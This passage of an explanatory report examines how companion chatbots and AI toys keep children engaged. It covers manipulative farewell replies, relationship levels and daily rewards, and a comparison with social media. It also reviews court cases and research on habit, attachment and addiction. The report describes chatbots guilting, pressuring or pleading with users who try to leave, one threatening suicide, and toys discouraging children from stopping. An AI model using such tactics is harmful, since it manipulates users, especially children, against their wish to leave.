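To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total and no children. In the main one, 1,161 people talked with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, and then the researchers told them to send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results.

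| Tactic | Reply in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the reply | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
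| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five replies led people to send more messages, write more words and stay longer. The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye, comes from the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. That hint raised the average from a very low 0.23 messages to 3.60 and kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16.

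Some of this effect occurs because anyone who wants to hear the chatbot's "one more thing" has to write back. The experiment also gave people no particular reason to leave. A child might ignore the same message when they have a bus to catch but welcome it when they are putting off going to bed.

After the chat, people rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply appeared. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of the extra engagement after the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not for the extra time, which suggests short bursts of protest. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the increase. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people rated from memory, so the evidence that the feelings prolonged the chats is weaker than the evidence that the replies did.

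De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the continued conversations. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. After a chatbot described grabbing one person by the arm, the person suggested talking again after eight that evening. So much of the added engagement came from people who were trying to leave politely.

In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute chats, so it doesn't depend on a long acquaintance. It isn't known whether guilt would work on someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year.

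Pressing for an answer, implying hurt and describing restraint also made people more inclined to quit the app. The hint prolonged chats the most without having this effect, so a company that tracked both session length and complaints would have most reason to keep that tactic, the one users object to least. The experiments show that these replies delay leaving, but none measured whether people came back the next day, so they don't show that the replies build a habit.

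Less controlled evidence suggests that chatbots make similar appeals when a user wants to leave for good. When Rauh and colleagues told the five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete them, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply." Linky and Replika asked for reasons. HiWaifu's character sounded slightly hurt but walked away. The researchers sent each app only one such message, so another attempt might have produced a different reply. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman who had tried to break up with a character on Character.AI. It threatened to kill itself, which left her afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

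### Relationship levels, daily rewards and gifts

Companion apps also use levels and points, as games do. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky, Paradot and Replika use levels to measure the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot also awards relationship points. Levels show users how much they have put into the relationship, and users would lose that record by moving to another app.

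The same three apps give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. This resembles a streak, a count of consecutive days that resets to zero when the user misses one. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who collected it were likely to see the prices too. Linky also sold random draws of cards of varying rarity, which the researchers classed as gambling.

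Users can spend the currency on items for their character. When they bought something in Replika, the character acted pleased, so spending money brought an emotional reward. Conflict can also lead users to spend money. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would get angry and block her, and she had to win it back. That quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more.

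Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, argue that a paywall is more troubling when a young person is attached to the chatbot behind it. They would allow a chatbot to build rapport with minors for a definite purpose, such as tutoring, but never for the sake of attachment. They base their argument on child development and present no new data on how paywalls affect children.

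Rauh and colleagues recorded which features the apps had but did not test whether those features increase use. Daily rewards plausibly get people to open an app, but some may collect the coins and leave without chatting. The audit also did not cover ChatGPT or Character.AI, the chatbots that children use most, so children may rarely encounter the features it found.

### AI toys that prompt more play

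An AI toy can prompt a child to keep talking even if the child has no phone. Common Sense Media staff tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, for the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), using accounts set to ages from 6 to 13. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation. When another tester asked Miko 3 whether they could talk all night, it answered "Of course" and then asked about favourite animals. When asked whether it liked talking to the tester as much as the tester liked talking to it, Miko 3 replied, "Not as much as I like you." When a tester raised concerns about overuse, Bondu said it was "real as your friend".

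Some AI toys also use virtual coins and gems, and some limit free use to 30 hours a month, or about an hour a day. If parents can pay for more time when the free hours run out, the limit becomes a way to sell it, and the child's distress can add to the pressure to buy. Without the option to pay for more, the same limit might protect a child from overuse.

AI toys may also make it harder for children to stop playing. The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, reported in 2025 on four AI toys for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. PIRG said two of the toys "at times discouraged us from leaving" when testers said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Such responses make it harder for adults to end playtime.

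The testers were all adults, and neither organisation measured how long children play. Common Sense Media infers from the toys' features that companies deliberately build them to create attachment, but the features alone can't show what the companies intended.

Even an ordinary function, such as a battery warning, can have this effect on a small child. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe two children, aged 5 and 6, playing with an AI toy they had named Gremmy. They put it to bed beside their stuffed animals and came back to it throughout the day, as children do with favourite toys. When its battery ran low, Gremmy told the 5-year-old to find a charger, and he started searching the house. Unlike an adult, who would treat the warning as information, he treated it as a task. Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that the toy should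 have sent him to a grown-up.

### Designed or learned

Companies chose to build the relationship levels, daily rewards and notifications, but it is often harder to tell why a chatbot gives a clinging reply. A developer may have written hidden instructions telling the character to object when users leave. Training on engagement may have favoured such replies without anyone intending it. The model may also have learned them from fiction and human conversation, where people often protest at partings. On apps with user-made characters, another user may have written a possessive persona. The character that threatened suicide was made by a user and based on a figure from a novel who had a mental illness.

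De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains the replies they found. They chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so their figures partly reflect the characters available. Chai, whose engineers openly trained a filter to prolong conversations, had the lowest share of manipulative farewells among the five apps, though it may have changed its methods since. Training can also have the opposite effect, as when Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye too often. In the audit by Rauh and colleagues, 67 of the 171 human-like cues came from the app's interface, 84 from text or images the model generated, and 20 from a source the researchers couldn't determine.

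How much a company is to blame for a chatbot that pleads with children depends on how the pleading arose. A company that instructs a character to plead has chosen to manipulate children. If the model picked up the behaviour in training, the company may only have been careless, but it makes a choice if it keeps the behaviour for the sake of good usage figures after someone has pointed it out. It also makes a choice when it picks the winner of a user trial without checking how that version responds to goodbyes.

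Whether a designer wrote a message or the model learned to produce it matters much less for its effect on the user. In the main farewell experiment, the researchers inserted fixed sentences into the chat, which prolonged it even though Jessie had not learned them in training. A nine-year-old who reads "Please don't leave, I need you!" sees the same words either way. The origin does affect the remedy. A company can delete a level system in an afternoon, but to remove a learned behaviour it has to test the model by saying goodbye to many characters in many ways, retrain it or filter its replies, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

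## How chatbots differ from social media feeds and games

Social media companies and game makers were tuning their products for repeated use long before chatbots became popular, and much of the alarm about chatbots draws on that history. In their introduction to McLean's essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We’re Giving It Our Hearts*, Jon Haidt and Zach Rausch, two critics of social media, write that business models built on engagement led to widespread addiction, and they warn against making the same mistake with AI companions. Their warning depends on the products working alike, which is only partly true.

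### How feeds and games hold attention

A social media feed is a stream of posts that an app picks and orders for each user. The ranking software predicts what the user would do with each available post, multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. In simplified form:

score = a × P(like) + b × P(comment) + c × expected seconds of viewing

Suppose the weights a, b and c are 1, 5 and 0.1. A girl has a 30% chance of liking a classmate's photo and a 2% chance of commenting on it, and would look at it for 4 seconds, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8. She has a 10% chance of liking a prank video and a 1% chance of commenting on it, but would watch it for 25 seconds, so it scores 0.1 + 0.05 + 2.5 = 2.65. The app shows her the video first, although she is three times as likely to like the photo.

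Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen, so the feed has no last page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. With both features, the user continues by default and has to decide to stop.

Feeds also offer unpredictable rewards. In laboratory experiments, animals that had received food after a varying number of lever presses kept pressing longer once the food stopped than animals that had received it after every press. Slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. A teenager who refreshes a feed may find a message from a friend, a funny video or nothing new. Some games sell loot boxes, whose contents players learn only after paying. Feeds are less like slot machines than loot boxes are, because much of their unpredictability comes from friends posting when they feel like it.

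Likes add a social reward that other people can see and count. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* describes two brain-imaging studies in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated feed. Both giving and receiving likes were associated with activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. That region also responds to food, money and music, so its activity shows that likes are pleasant but does not show that they are addictive.

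Notifications bring people back to an app after they close it, and streaks give them a reason to return every day. On Snapchat, two friends keep a streak going by sending each other a picture every day, so a child who forgets breaks it for the friend too. Games use daily quests, levels and rare items in much the same way. Team games also create obligations, since a player who leaves halfway through a match lets the others down.

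### Five points of comparison

| | Social media feed | Online game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product personalises | Which existing posts appear, and in what order | Opponents, difficulty and offers | The reply itself |
| Who supplies the reward | Mostly peers and video makers | The game's rules and other players | The model |
| What the user must do | Watch and scroll | Play, often with practice | Write or speak, and often disclose something personal |
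| What ends a session | Nothing in the feed | The end of a match or level | A finished exchange, unless the chatbot reopens it |
| What leaving costs socially | Contact with friends and news of the group | Teammates, rank and items | No human contact, but a familiar character and its memory |

A feed can only choose among existing posts. If nobody has posted about a 13-year-old's quarrel with her cousin, the feed can't show her anything about it, while a chatbot can write about it in seconds. A chatbot can still select replies much as a feed ranks posts. Chai's filter scored several drafts, all written for one user, and displayed the one with the highest score. Chatbot replies are also harder to study because they usually appear only in private chats. Researchers can set up accounts to see which videos a feed recommends to 13-year-olds, but they can't as easily find out what a chatbot has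 told a particular child over six months.

Chatbots also offer a different kind of reward. A like from a classmate is some indication of a teenager's standing at school, and she can't be sure of getting it, whereas a chatbot's approval is nearly always available and doesn't affect her standing. The theory of unpredictable rewards therefore fits chatbots less well than it fits feeds. Some chatbots have a button that produces a new reply, which users could press repeatedly in the hope of a better one. But Chai's retention results suggest that people come back more for reliably good replies than for the chance of a good one.

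A child can watch a feed for an hour without saying or typing anything. A chatbot conversation stops when the child stops contributing, so it takes more effort and reveals more about the child. If a boy is worried about his weight, a feed's algorithm can only infer this from a pause over a video, but he may tell a chatbot, and its next reply can address the worry directly.

A chatbot waits for an answer after every reply, which gives the child a possible stopping point. A question at the end of a reply encourages the child to continue, somewhat as autoplay does for video, but the child must still decide to respond. Sessions can still be long. According to McLean, Character.AI reported an average visit of about 29 minutes shortly after its launch, and said that average time on the platform rose to more than two hours once a user had sent a first message. Both figures come from the company,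 and the second excludes visitors who never sent a message.

Leaving a social network is hard partly because other people stay. A boy who deletes the app his friends use to make plans may miss those plans, so parents who act alone can leave their child isolated. A family can remove a companion app without waiting for other families, though the child may still feel a loss. *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, Gill's review for the American Institute for Boys and Men, cites reports of distress resembling grief among users of Soulmate after the companion service shut down.

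### Attention or attachment

Gill writes that companion chatbots are "designed for attachment, not just engagement". He says they adapt to a user's emotional state, start conversations, and present themselves as caring and loyal. A feed has no character for users to grow fond of. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives Gill's claim some support, because warmer chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended.

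McLean, by contrast, argues that the makers of the same products measure success by how long users stay and how often they return, and that engagement is "the real product". The published training methods fit her description better. Chai and Meta both tuned their chatbots for usage measures like those social media companies track, and neither trained its chatbot to maximise a measure of how attached people felt. Attachment may be a way to raise usage or a side effect of trying to raise it. A company tuning for these measures would have reason to make its characters less affectionate if that brought more people back.

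The contrast also doesn't hold when the products overlap. Meta offers AI characters in Instagram, and Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, has AI companions that include an anime girlfriend. A teenager can move from a feed to a chatbot without leaving the app, and the same company gains from both.

Children were fond of game characters long before language models let those characters answer anything a player says. In the 1990s children fed and cleaned up after Tamagotchis, egg-shaped electronic pets that died if neglected, and role-playing games let players befriend or marry scripted characters. Gill expects AI companions to become teammates in games, which would combine a game's goals with a chatbot's conversation.

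Feeds create attachments too. A ten-year-old who watches a YouTuber every afternoon may feel she knows him and miss him when he stops posting, though he doesn't know her. This one-sided tie to a media figure is called a parasocial bond. A chatbot adds an individual reply. Some products now combine parasocial bonds with individual replies. CarynAI, a chatbot version of an influencer, charged users by the minute, and Gill cites it as an example of making money from parasocial romance.

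Among chatbots, assistants are the clearest exception to the claim about attachment. A boy who asks ChatGPT to check a chemistry equation and then closes the app hasn't formed a bond with it, and most of teenagers' chatbot use is practical in this way. The claim applies to certain characters and certain ways of using them, so it doesn't distinguish chatbots in general from feeds.

### What social media research can contribute

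People debating chatbots often claim that frequently checking social media changes the developing brain, and that compulsive use of it matters more than the hours spent on it.

The best-known evidence for the first is *Association of Habitual Checking Behaviors on Social Media With Longitudinal Functional Brain Development* (Maza et al., 2023), which followed 169 American students who were 12 or 13 at the start. The students reported how often they checked Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat, and the researchers classed those who checked at least 15 times a day as habitual checkers. The researchers scanned the students' brains once a year for three years during a task in which a quick response could earn a smiling face or avoid an angry one. As the students waited for this feedback, habitual checkers at first showed less activity than the others in regions including the amygdala and ventral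 striatum, but their activity rose over the years. In students who seldom checked, activity started higher and fell.

The groups already differed at the first scan, so the study can't show whether checking changed the students' brains or whether students with different brains checked more. A changed response to faces is also not harmful in itself. *Navigating the Algorithm*, a review of research on social media and adolescent mental health, notes that other studies of brain development and screen use found no effect on the brain's functional organisation.

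The main evidence for the second claim is *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health in US Youths*, by Xiao and colleagues (2025). They used data on 4,285 American children, who were ten years old on average at the start, and looked at their mental health four years later. "Addictive use" meant a high score on questions about things like craving, failed attempts to cut down and distress without the device, which is not the same as a diagnosis. Nearly a third of the children had scores for social media or mobile phones that rose from about age 11.

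Children whose scores for addictive social media use rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of children whose scores stayed low (95% confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85). Children whose scores climbed to a high peak had 2.39 times the risk. About 5% of all the children reported suicidal behaviour in the fourth year, so most children in every group reported none. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

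The timing of the measurements weakens this last result as evidence against counting hours. Xiao and colleagues measured screen time when the children were about ten, before many had a phone or a social media account, but tracked addictive use into adolescence. Measuring screen time at 13 would have been a fairer test of whether hours matter. The trajectories of addictive use also overlapped in time with the outcomes, so some children may have turned to their phones because they were already suicidal.

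Evidence from the same national cohort makes such reverse causation plausible. *Prospective Predictors of Adolescent Screen Time and Problematic Screen Use* (Grund and Luciana, 2025) studied 4,754 children whose screen use was minimal at ages 9 and 10. Those who scored higher on urgency, a form of impulsivity, had more screen time at ages 12 to 15. Some of the difference between heavy and light users therefore existed before the heavy use began.

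Another problem is that the questionnaires can count troubled relationships as a sign of addiction. In a Korean study, *Association between Smartphone Addiction and Suicide*, adolescents at risk of smartphone addiction were more likely to report suicidal thoughts and attempts. The addiction scale included items on whether smartphone use had caused severe conflicts with friends or a hard time with family, and the adolescents who agreed strongly with those items were at higher risk. Troubled relationships could produce this result even if the phone did little harm.

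Studies also disagree about the size of the effects. *Excessive Screen Time Among U.S. High School Students* reports that studies often find only weak to modest associations between screen time and poor mental health, and sometimes no statistically significant ones. *Reciprocal Relationships between Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms and Screen Media Use* found no substantial link between the two over time. Yet *Trajectories of Screen Time across Adolescence* found more depression at age 20 among young people whose online chatting and surfing had increased than among those with low or moderate screen use, even after accounting for earlier depression. An average effect close to zero could also result from harm to some children and benefits to others.

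How far these findings apply to chatbots depends on what produced each result. Maza and colleagues measured checking on platforms full of peers and tested the brain's response to faces, so their findings may not extend to a program that cannot accept or reject anyone. Research on like counts, comparison with classmates' photos or bullying by peers is even less relevant to a private chat. The findings on loss of control are more likely to apply. Xiao and colleagues also found higher suicide-related risks among children with high addictive use of video games, which have no feed and often no likes. If compulsive use is a problem with both social media and games, it could be a problem with chatbots too, but this would need to be tested on children who use them. Researchers could start as Grund and Luciana did, by measuring children's impulsivity and mood before they have used the product much.

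### The trials of 2026

American courts have had to decide how far design is responsible for harm in individual cases. The first personal lawsuit to reach a verdict was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM sued several companies in Los Angeles. TikTok and Snap settled, while Meta and YouTube went to trial, Fortune reported. The case centred on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*. Meta's lawyer told the jury that scientists disagree about whether social media addiction exists.

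On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay) reports that the jury also found each company's negligence to be a substantial factor in causing harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the main one. *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026) lists $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies had appealed by July, according to ABC News (2026).

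The next Los Angeles trial, in a case brought by two teenagers, ended during jury selection. Meta settled first, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap followed. Nearly 3,000 coordinated cases remain, and the next round is set for 16 March 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027* (2026).

New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection and public nuisance law. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. In August a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had also created a public nuisance, calling them "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, as Tech Policy Press reported. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month. Meta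 said it would appeal.

Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, ending a federal trial in Oakland before any verdict. The settlement, which needs court approval, includes default daily time limits and a block on overnight use that only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General. The Record reports that young users will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. But infinite scroll remains, and one critic quoted by Techopedia said the states had "put a meter on the machine" without changing it. Meta's agreement to these terms doesn't establish that its design caused harm.

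Part of the legal reasoning could apply to chatbots. Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for hosting what other people post. The New Mexico Department of Justice explains that the state avoided this obstacle by suing over Meta's own conduct in designing its products. Legal Examiner reports that Meta, in its appeal of the Los Angeles case, has argued that the problem is users' content and not the design. A chatbot company would find that argument harder to make, because its own model generates the replies, though it could make a version of it where users create the characters. It might also argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech, a defence that applies less naturally to autoplay.

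The duty to warn applies most easily to chatbots, since it doesn't depend on a feed. Because findings about infinite scroll don't apply to chatbots, a plaintiff would have to identify another feature, such as a reply that pleads with a child not to leave, and show that it contributed to the harm. The New Mexico order includes restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots, according to PBS News, but the ruling concerned Facebook and Instagram as a whole and didn't separately find that chatbots injured anyone.

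Chatbot makers' own records could matter as much as these precedents. Meta has publicly reported that it optimised its characters for engagement, and OpenAI's staff objected to a version of ChatGPT before its release. Such evidence would help a plaintiff show that a company knew what it was building. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the chatbot harmed a particular child, who may already have had problems before using it.

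## Habit, dependence, attachment and addiction

Newspapers called the Los Angeles case an addiction trial, and many parents and teenagers use the same word about chatbots. Researchers don't always define it more precisely. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites a study that describes generative AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI combined with difficulty stopping. Either can occur without the other. A girl may be fond of a character she talks to only on Saturdays, while a boy may spend every evening on an app and not care which character answers. Habit, emotional dependence, attachment and addiction lead to different predictions about what a child will do when something changes, such as the bedtime routine or the app, and parents and researchers can check those predictions.

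### How a habit forms

A habit is a behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little deliberation. People acquire one by repeating the behaviour in a stable setting, which builds an association between cue and behaviour (*What is habit and how can it be used*, 2024). Suppose a boy asks a chatbot for a story each night after brushing his teeth. At first he has to think of it, but after enough nights, putting down the toothbrush prompts him to reach for the tablet. Psychologists call this automaticity. An automatic action takes little effort or attention, starts without a conscious decision and is hard to hold back.

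Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, measured how automaticity grows. They asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy action, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running before dinner, and to repeat it after the same cue every day for 84 days. The volunteers regularly rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave a score from 0 to 42. For many of them the score rose quickly and then levelled off, following this curve:

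y = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the plateau that the score approaches, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, c sets how fast the score rises, and e is a constant of about 2.718. Among the people whose scores fitted the curve well, the median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days. The fastest took 18 days, and the estimate for the slowest was 254 days.

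For someone who starts from zero, b equals a, so the share of the plateau reached by day x is 1 − e^(−cx). If that share is 95% on day 66, c is about 0.045, and the habit reaches about 47% of its eventual strength in the first two weeks. The share rises by about 27 percentage points in the first week, but by only 2 in the week before day 66.

These numbers can't predict how long a child would take to form a habit of using a chatbot. The volunteers were adults with an average age of 27 who chose habits they wanted, nearly all involving eating, drinking or exercise. The curve also fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who provided enough data. Exercise took about one and a half times as long to become automatic as eating or drinking. This may be because complex actions take longer, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance. Opening a chatbot app is the part of using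 it most likely to become automatic because it is simple, while the child still has to think of something to say.

To test for a habit, a parent can change the cue. If the boy's bedtime chats are a habit, he will sometimes open the app with nothing to ask, and he will do so less often during a week at his grandparents' house, where his evening routine is different. If he goes looking for the tablet there too, habit alone doesn't explain his use. One night without the app would show little, because Lally and colleagues found that missing one day barely lowered automaticity. They cite an earlier study of exercise in which people who missed a whole week were less likely to keep exercising.

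The large surveys by eSafety, Pew and Common Sense Media measured how often children use chatbots but not how strong their habits are, so they can't show how many daily users use them out of habit. Researchers could find out by giving children the questionnaire that Lally and colleagues used, which others have already given to adolescents to study sugary drinks.

### Emotional dependence and attachment

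Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or mood regulation so much that it is hard to manage without it. The amount of use is a poor indicator of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people who use a chatbot equally often may be enjoying themselves, seeking a little extra reassurance or relying on it to control their emotions.

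A child's reaction to being without the chatbot on a bad day helps show whether she depends on it. A girl who has quarrelled with her best friend and finds the app down may grumble, then ring a cousin or go to bed early. If she repeatedly can't settle until the app is working again, she depends on it. That is a reason to help her find other sources of comfort, but it doesn't by itself mean she has a disorder.

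Attachment has a narrower meaning in psychology than in everyday speech, and liking someone or spending a lot of time with them is not enough to qualify. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists the four functions of an attachment bond: seeking closeness to someone, using them as a safe haven, using them as a secure base, and feeling distress at separation. These are easiest to see in a toddler at a playground, who keeps her father in sight, runs to him when she falls, climbs higher because he is nearby, and cries if he leaves.

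A chatbot that comforts a child may be only a safe haven. The secure base is probably the hardest function to demonstrate, because researchers would have to show that the child explores more of the world because the chatbot is there. For example, a shy boy might talk over his first day at a new school with a character and, as a result, speak to more of his classmates. If he talks to the character but avoids his classmates, the chatbot is not acting as a secure base.

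The evidence for separation distress is stronger, though most of it comes from adults. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* describes a study of 25 Replika users in Norway, all aged 22 or over, in which updates and technical faults could lead to grief and end the relationship.

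Distress at losing a chatbot could reflect addiction, attachment or ordinary disappointment. When Replika removed erotic role play, users reacted with anger, distress and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal, but notes that they may not be clinically diagnosable. If a child reacted the same way, an attachment researcher could see separation distress, and a parent might see ordinary disappointment. Offering a substitute would help distinguish these explanations. A child attached to one character should get little comfort from an equally capable replacement, whereas a child who craves the activity should accept any app that provides it. Ordinary disappointment should fade within days, with or without a substitute.

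Some researchers think that companions already qualify as attachment figures. Harvard D3, a research institute, presents the view that they are "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, reply personally and pose little risk of rejection. In one study it describes, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. This is good evidence that these users felt close to their companions, but it doesn't show whether a companion serves as a secure base. Family researchers also disagree on the question. McDaniel and colleagues argued in 2025 that people's dealings with conversational AI increasingly resemble the processes described in attachment theory. Guler, Coskun and Baser published a reply, *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems*.

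### Addiction and ordinary enthusiasm

Researchers who study addiction to activities rather than drugs often use six components proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The activity dominates the person's thoughts and time (salience), and the person uses it to change how they feel (mood modification). They need more of it to get the same effect (tolerance) and feel bad without it (withdrawal). It clashes with their relationships, their other activities or their own wishes (conflict), and they return to the old pattern after trying to stop (relapse).

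Critics object that people using these components can mistake an ordinary enthusiasm for an illness. A ten-year-old who loves football may think about it in every lesson, play to cheer herself up and want ever longer games. She may sulk when rain cancels a match, argue with her parents about homework, and start playing again a week after swearing that she has given up. She arguably shows all six components, yet few people would say she needs treatment. Dolan cites a 2017 paper in the journal *Addiction* that, for this reason, called for strict criteria.

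As the football example shows, the components leave out how serious the consequences are and whether the person could change course. "Problematic use" is a more cautious term for use that involves loss of control, crowds out other activities, or continues despite harm. It doesn't imply that the child has an illness. A test for addiction should be stricter and require that the loss of control lasts and does real damage. A girl who uses a companion chatbot for three hours a day but easily drops it in exam week would not count as addicted under that test, even if her parents dislike how much she uses it.

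*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that people can become compulsive about rewarding activities even when no drug is involved, and that chatbots share features with activities known to have this effect. They are always available and give fast, personal feedback with little social risk. These features make addiction to chatbots plausible, but only evidence about users can show whether it occurs.

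### Four cases

A nine-year-old chats with a character every night at bedtime and shows no distress when she can't. This looks like a habit, since the time and place prompt it and nothing suggests that she needs it. Her parents could check by reading to her instead for a week. If she accepts the change after an evening or two, she doesn't meet the tests for dependence or addiction. If she lies awake asking for that particular character, attachment or dependence becomes more likely. Even a habit can be harmful, for example if the chats keep her up until ten and she loses sleep.

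A 15-year-old opens a companion app only when he is upset, perhaps twice a month. He uses it as a safe haven, which is one of the four functions of attachment, and to change his mood, which is one of the six components of addiction. Many people ring a friend or go for a run for the same purpose. He could still be emotionally dependent on the app if nothing else calms him. His usage log would look like a casual user's, so it is more useful to know what he does when he is upset and can't open the app.

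A 14-year-old has deleted a chatbot app five times and reinstalled it each time. Habit explains this poorly, because downloading an app and logging in again takes several deliberate steps. She seems to want two incompatible things, which fits the components of conflict and relapse. If her mother made her delete the app, reinstalling it may show only that she disagreed. If she deleted it because she was missing school and then went back anyway, her use is problematic, and a clinician would have reason to ask about the other components. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports on an analysis of 334 online posts and comments in which other users described failed attempts to quit.

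A pupil who opens a chatbot whenever he meets a hard problem may be acting out of habit. If difficulty has become a cue, he will reach for the chatbot even when he could solve the problem himself in a minute. Or he may be sensibly choosing to hand over work he finds tedious. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to an outside tool. Testing him without the chatbot would help distinguish these possibilities. If he pauses and then works through the problem, he probably had a habit or a preference. If he can't begin, he depends on the tool, though not for comfort. Attachment is the least likely explanation, because he presumably wouldn't miss ChatGPT if he switched to Gemini.

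### What teenagers wrote about Character.AI

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of young people who feel unable to stop using chatbots. The researchers, mainly at Drexel University, analysed posts from Reddit's Character.AI forum, which has more than 2.5 million members. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers.

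The team searched posts from January 2023 to April 2025 for words such as "addict", "dependent", "obsess", "attach" and "rely", and later added others, including "quit", "craving" and "unhealthy". The search returned 6,133 posts, which fell to 5,535 after the team removed 428 duplicates and 170 deleted posts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, picked out 497 that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds, and a manual check reduced these to 318 posts by 291 users, whose ages the team could not verify. On a trial set of 100 posts, the model's classification of which came from teenagers matched one researcher's fairly well (0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

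Most posts gave no reason for starting to use Character.AI, but those that did gave emotional reasons more often than playful ones. The researchers counted 39 posts about coping with stress or hardship, 24 about loneliness and 13 about mental health support, compared with 10 about creativity and 8 about entertainment or boredom. One teenager started after a girlfriend broke up with them. Another made a character to serve as a father figure.

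The researchers then looked in the posts for Griffiths's six components of addiction. The table gives the most common description for each component, and a post could count under more than one.

| Component | Most common description | Posts out of 318 | Other descriptions (number of posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 (19%) | Putting the app before everything else (40), worry about their own use (27), shame (18), giving up hobbies (16), worry from family or friends (10) |
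| Salience | Feeling attached to characters | 43 (14%) | Obsessive use (30), replacing missing human support (25), losing relationships (24), treating the chatbot as a companion or real person (22) |
| Withdrawal | Distress or anger at changes to the site | 22 (7%) | Trying similar sites (6), thinking about the app after quitting (5) |
| Relapse | Quitting and returning | 15 (5%) | – |
| Tolerance | Casual use that became serious | 13 (4%) | Spending more and more time (5) |
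| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 (4%) | – |

Some posts describe serious trouble. One teenager used Character.AI through break and lunch and had skipped classes to use it. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, more than half of the week's 168 hours. A third had given up drawing and writing fan fiction. One was too frightened to sleep before an update, in case a character the teenager called a lover was gone by morning. Others were less sure that anything was wrong, and one asked whether spending a lot of time on the app was really bad if it brought joy.

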